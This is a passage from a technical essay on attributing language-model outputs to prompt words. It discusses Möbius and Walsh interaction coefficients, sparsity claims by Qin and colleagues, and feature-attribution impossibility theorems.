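Statistical software often produces an answer anyway by choosing small coefficients. Suppose it fits the three averages exactly while minimizing the sum of the squared coefficients, excluding the constant. If the analyst codes a present instruction as 1 and an absent one as 0, the software splits the unexplained rise of 4 equally between A and the interaction, so the contrast is +2. If the analyst reverses the coding, the same procedure gives −1. The sign of the interaction changes with the coding even though the data are identical. Dupic and colleagues note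 more generally that reference-based and reference-free models are no longer equivalent once a penalty is added.

An analyst can fill the gap by writing the missing prompt and running it. Geneticists working with human populations cannot create missing combinations this way, which is why an unmeasured linked variant could mislead Hemani and colleagues. But some prompt features cannot be varied separately. Adding ten worked examples always makes the prompt longer, though the analyst can add ten irrelevant paragraphs for comparison. If no such comparison exists, the analyst should treat the two features as one and not try to separate their effects.

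### Does an exact match reveal the model's reasoning?

Qin and colleagues base their analysis on the universal matching property, a theorem stating that the model's output on any masked prompt exactly equals the sum of the Möbius coefficients of all the sets whose words all remain in the prompt. They conclude that the interactions these coefficients measure can count as the inference patterns that make up the model's internal logic.

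The theorem holds for every function, even one with randomly chosen outputs. The Möbius formula turns 2ⁿ outputs into 2ⁿ coefficients, and adding the coefficients recovers the outputs. Walsh coefficients also reproduce every output, although they can look very different from the Möbius coefficients, so we can't tell from an exact match which list, if either, describes what the model does.

Qin and colleagues' second argument does bear on the models themselves. They cite a proof by Ren and colleagues that neural networks encode only a sparse set of interactions, and they found in their own experiments that the largest 3% to 5% of interactions nearly reproduced the outputs on all masked prompts. Pure noise would not compress this well, because the largest 10% of its Walsh coefficients would explain only about 44% of the variance.

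Qin and colleagues' description looks shorter than it is when its length is given as a percentage of possible interactions. Besides ordinary interactions, which count when all their words are present, they allow "OR interactions", which count when any of their words is present. A question with 13 words then has 16,384 possible interactions for 8,192 outputs. The top 3% to 5% of these interactions is about 490 to 820 coefficients, or 6% to 10% of the number of outputs. A model with only single words and pairs has 92 coefficients. To show that the longer list reveals something about the model's reasoning, one would have to compare it with that simpler model and with an additive model whose output is passed through a curve.

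The list also has twice as many coefficients as outputs, so different sets of coefficients can produce the same outputs. Qin and colleagues use a technique that favors sparse solutions, so part of the sparsity comes from their choice of description. For example, if any one of ten copies of an instruction is enough to produce a behavior, a single OR interaction describes it, while ordinary interactions need 1,023 coefficients of equal magnitude.

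A simple mechanism may not have sparse Möbius coefficients. Suppose the output is 1 when at least seven of 13 words are present and 0 otherwise. This rule fits in one sentence, but it has 4,096 non-zero coefficients, the largest of which is 924. Sparsity shows that a short description of the outputs exists, but testing whether the network computes its answer that way requires experiments on its internal parts.

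The same distinction matters for the interactions that reversed sign when Qin and colleagues edited the template. An analyst should compare the outputs for all masked prompts under both templates before attributing the reversals to the model. If the outputs change only slightly while the coefficients change a lot, most of the instability comes from how the coefficients describe the outputs.

### The impossibility theorems

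*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) proves a more general limit on scores for single features. The theorem covers methods that, like Shapley values, are linear and complete (also called efficient). If the class of possible models is rich enough, then for any score a feature could receive and any way the output could respond to small changes in that feature, the class contains a model with both. Someone who sees only the score therefore can do no better than guess whether a small increase in the feature would raise or lower the output.

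When only one feature varies, the score from any complete method depends on the model's behavior at the baseline and at the full prompt, not on what happens between them. Suppose a prompt contains ten worked examples and the baseline contains none. If accuracy is 50% with none and 70% with ten, any complete method gives the examples a score of +20 points. In one model with this score, accuracy rises steadily from 50% to 70%, so deleting an example from the prompt lowers accuracy. In another, accuracy rises to 80% with five examples and then declines to 70% with ten, so deleting one raises accuracy.

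The theorem depends on three assumptions: the model's output can vary freely between the baseline and the input, the question is about small changes near the input, and the user has only the score. The first is reasonable for large neural networks. The second does not fit words that are either present or masked, but a similar problem arises for them. The French words and the words of "green hand" have equal Shapley values, yet masking one French word changes nothing, while masking "green" breaks the idiom. The third is the easiest to avoid, because anyone who can run the model can delete an example and look at the result.

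Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge that two different models can always have the same summary. They also prove that, for methods of this kind, the score places no limit on how the model behaves nearby.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) criticises the theorem for relying on complicated functions with many bends, and proves that linear single-feature attributions fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features. Two words are enough to make an additive description fail. In the "green hand" example, the best additive description is off by 1.5 in all four prompts, and no way of dividing the credit between the two words removes this error.

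*Sum-of-Parts* also proves that scores for groups of features can succeed where scores for single features fail. A score of 6 for "green" and "hand" as a group, added to the constant of −3, reproduces all four outputs. But the analyst first has to find the group, and 20 words form 1,048,555 groups of two or more. The analyst must also decide whether a group counts as present when all of its words are present or when any one is, and cannot decide this from the outputs alone.
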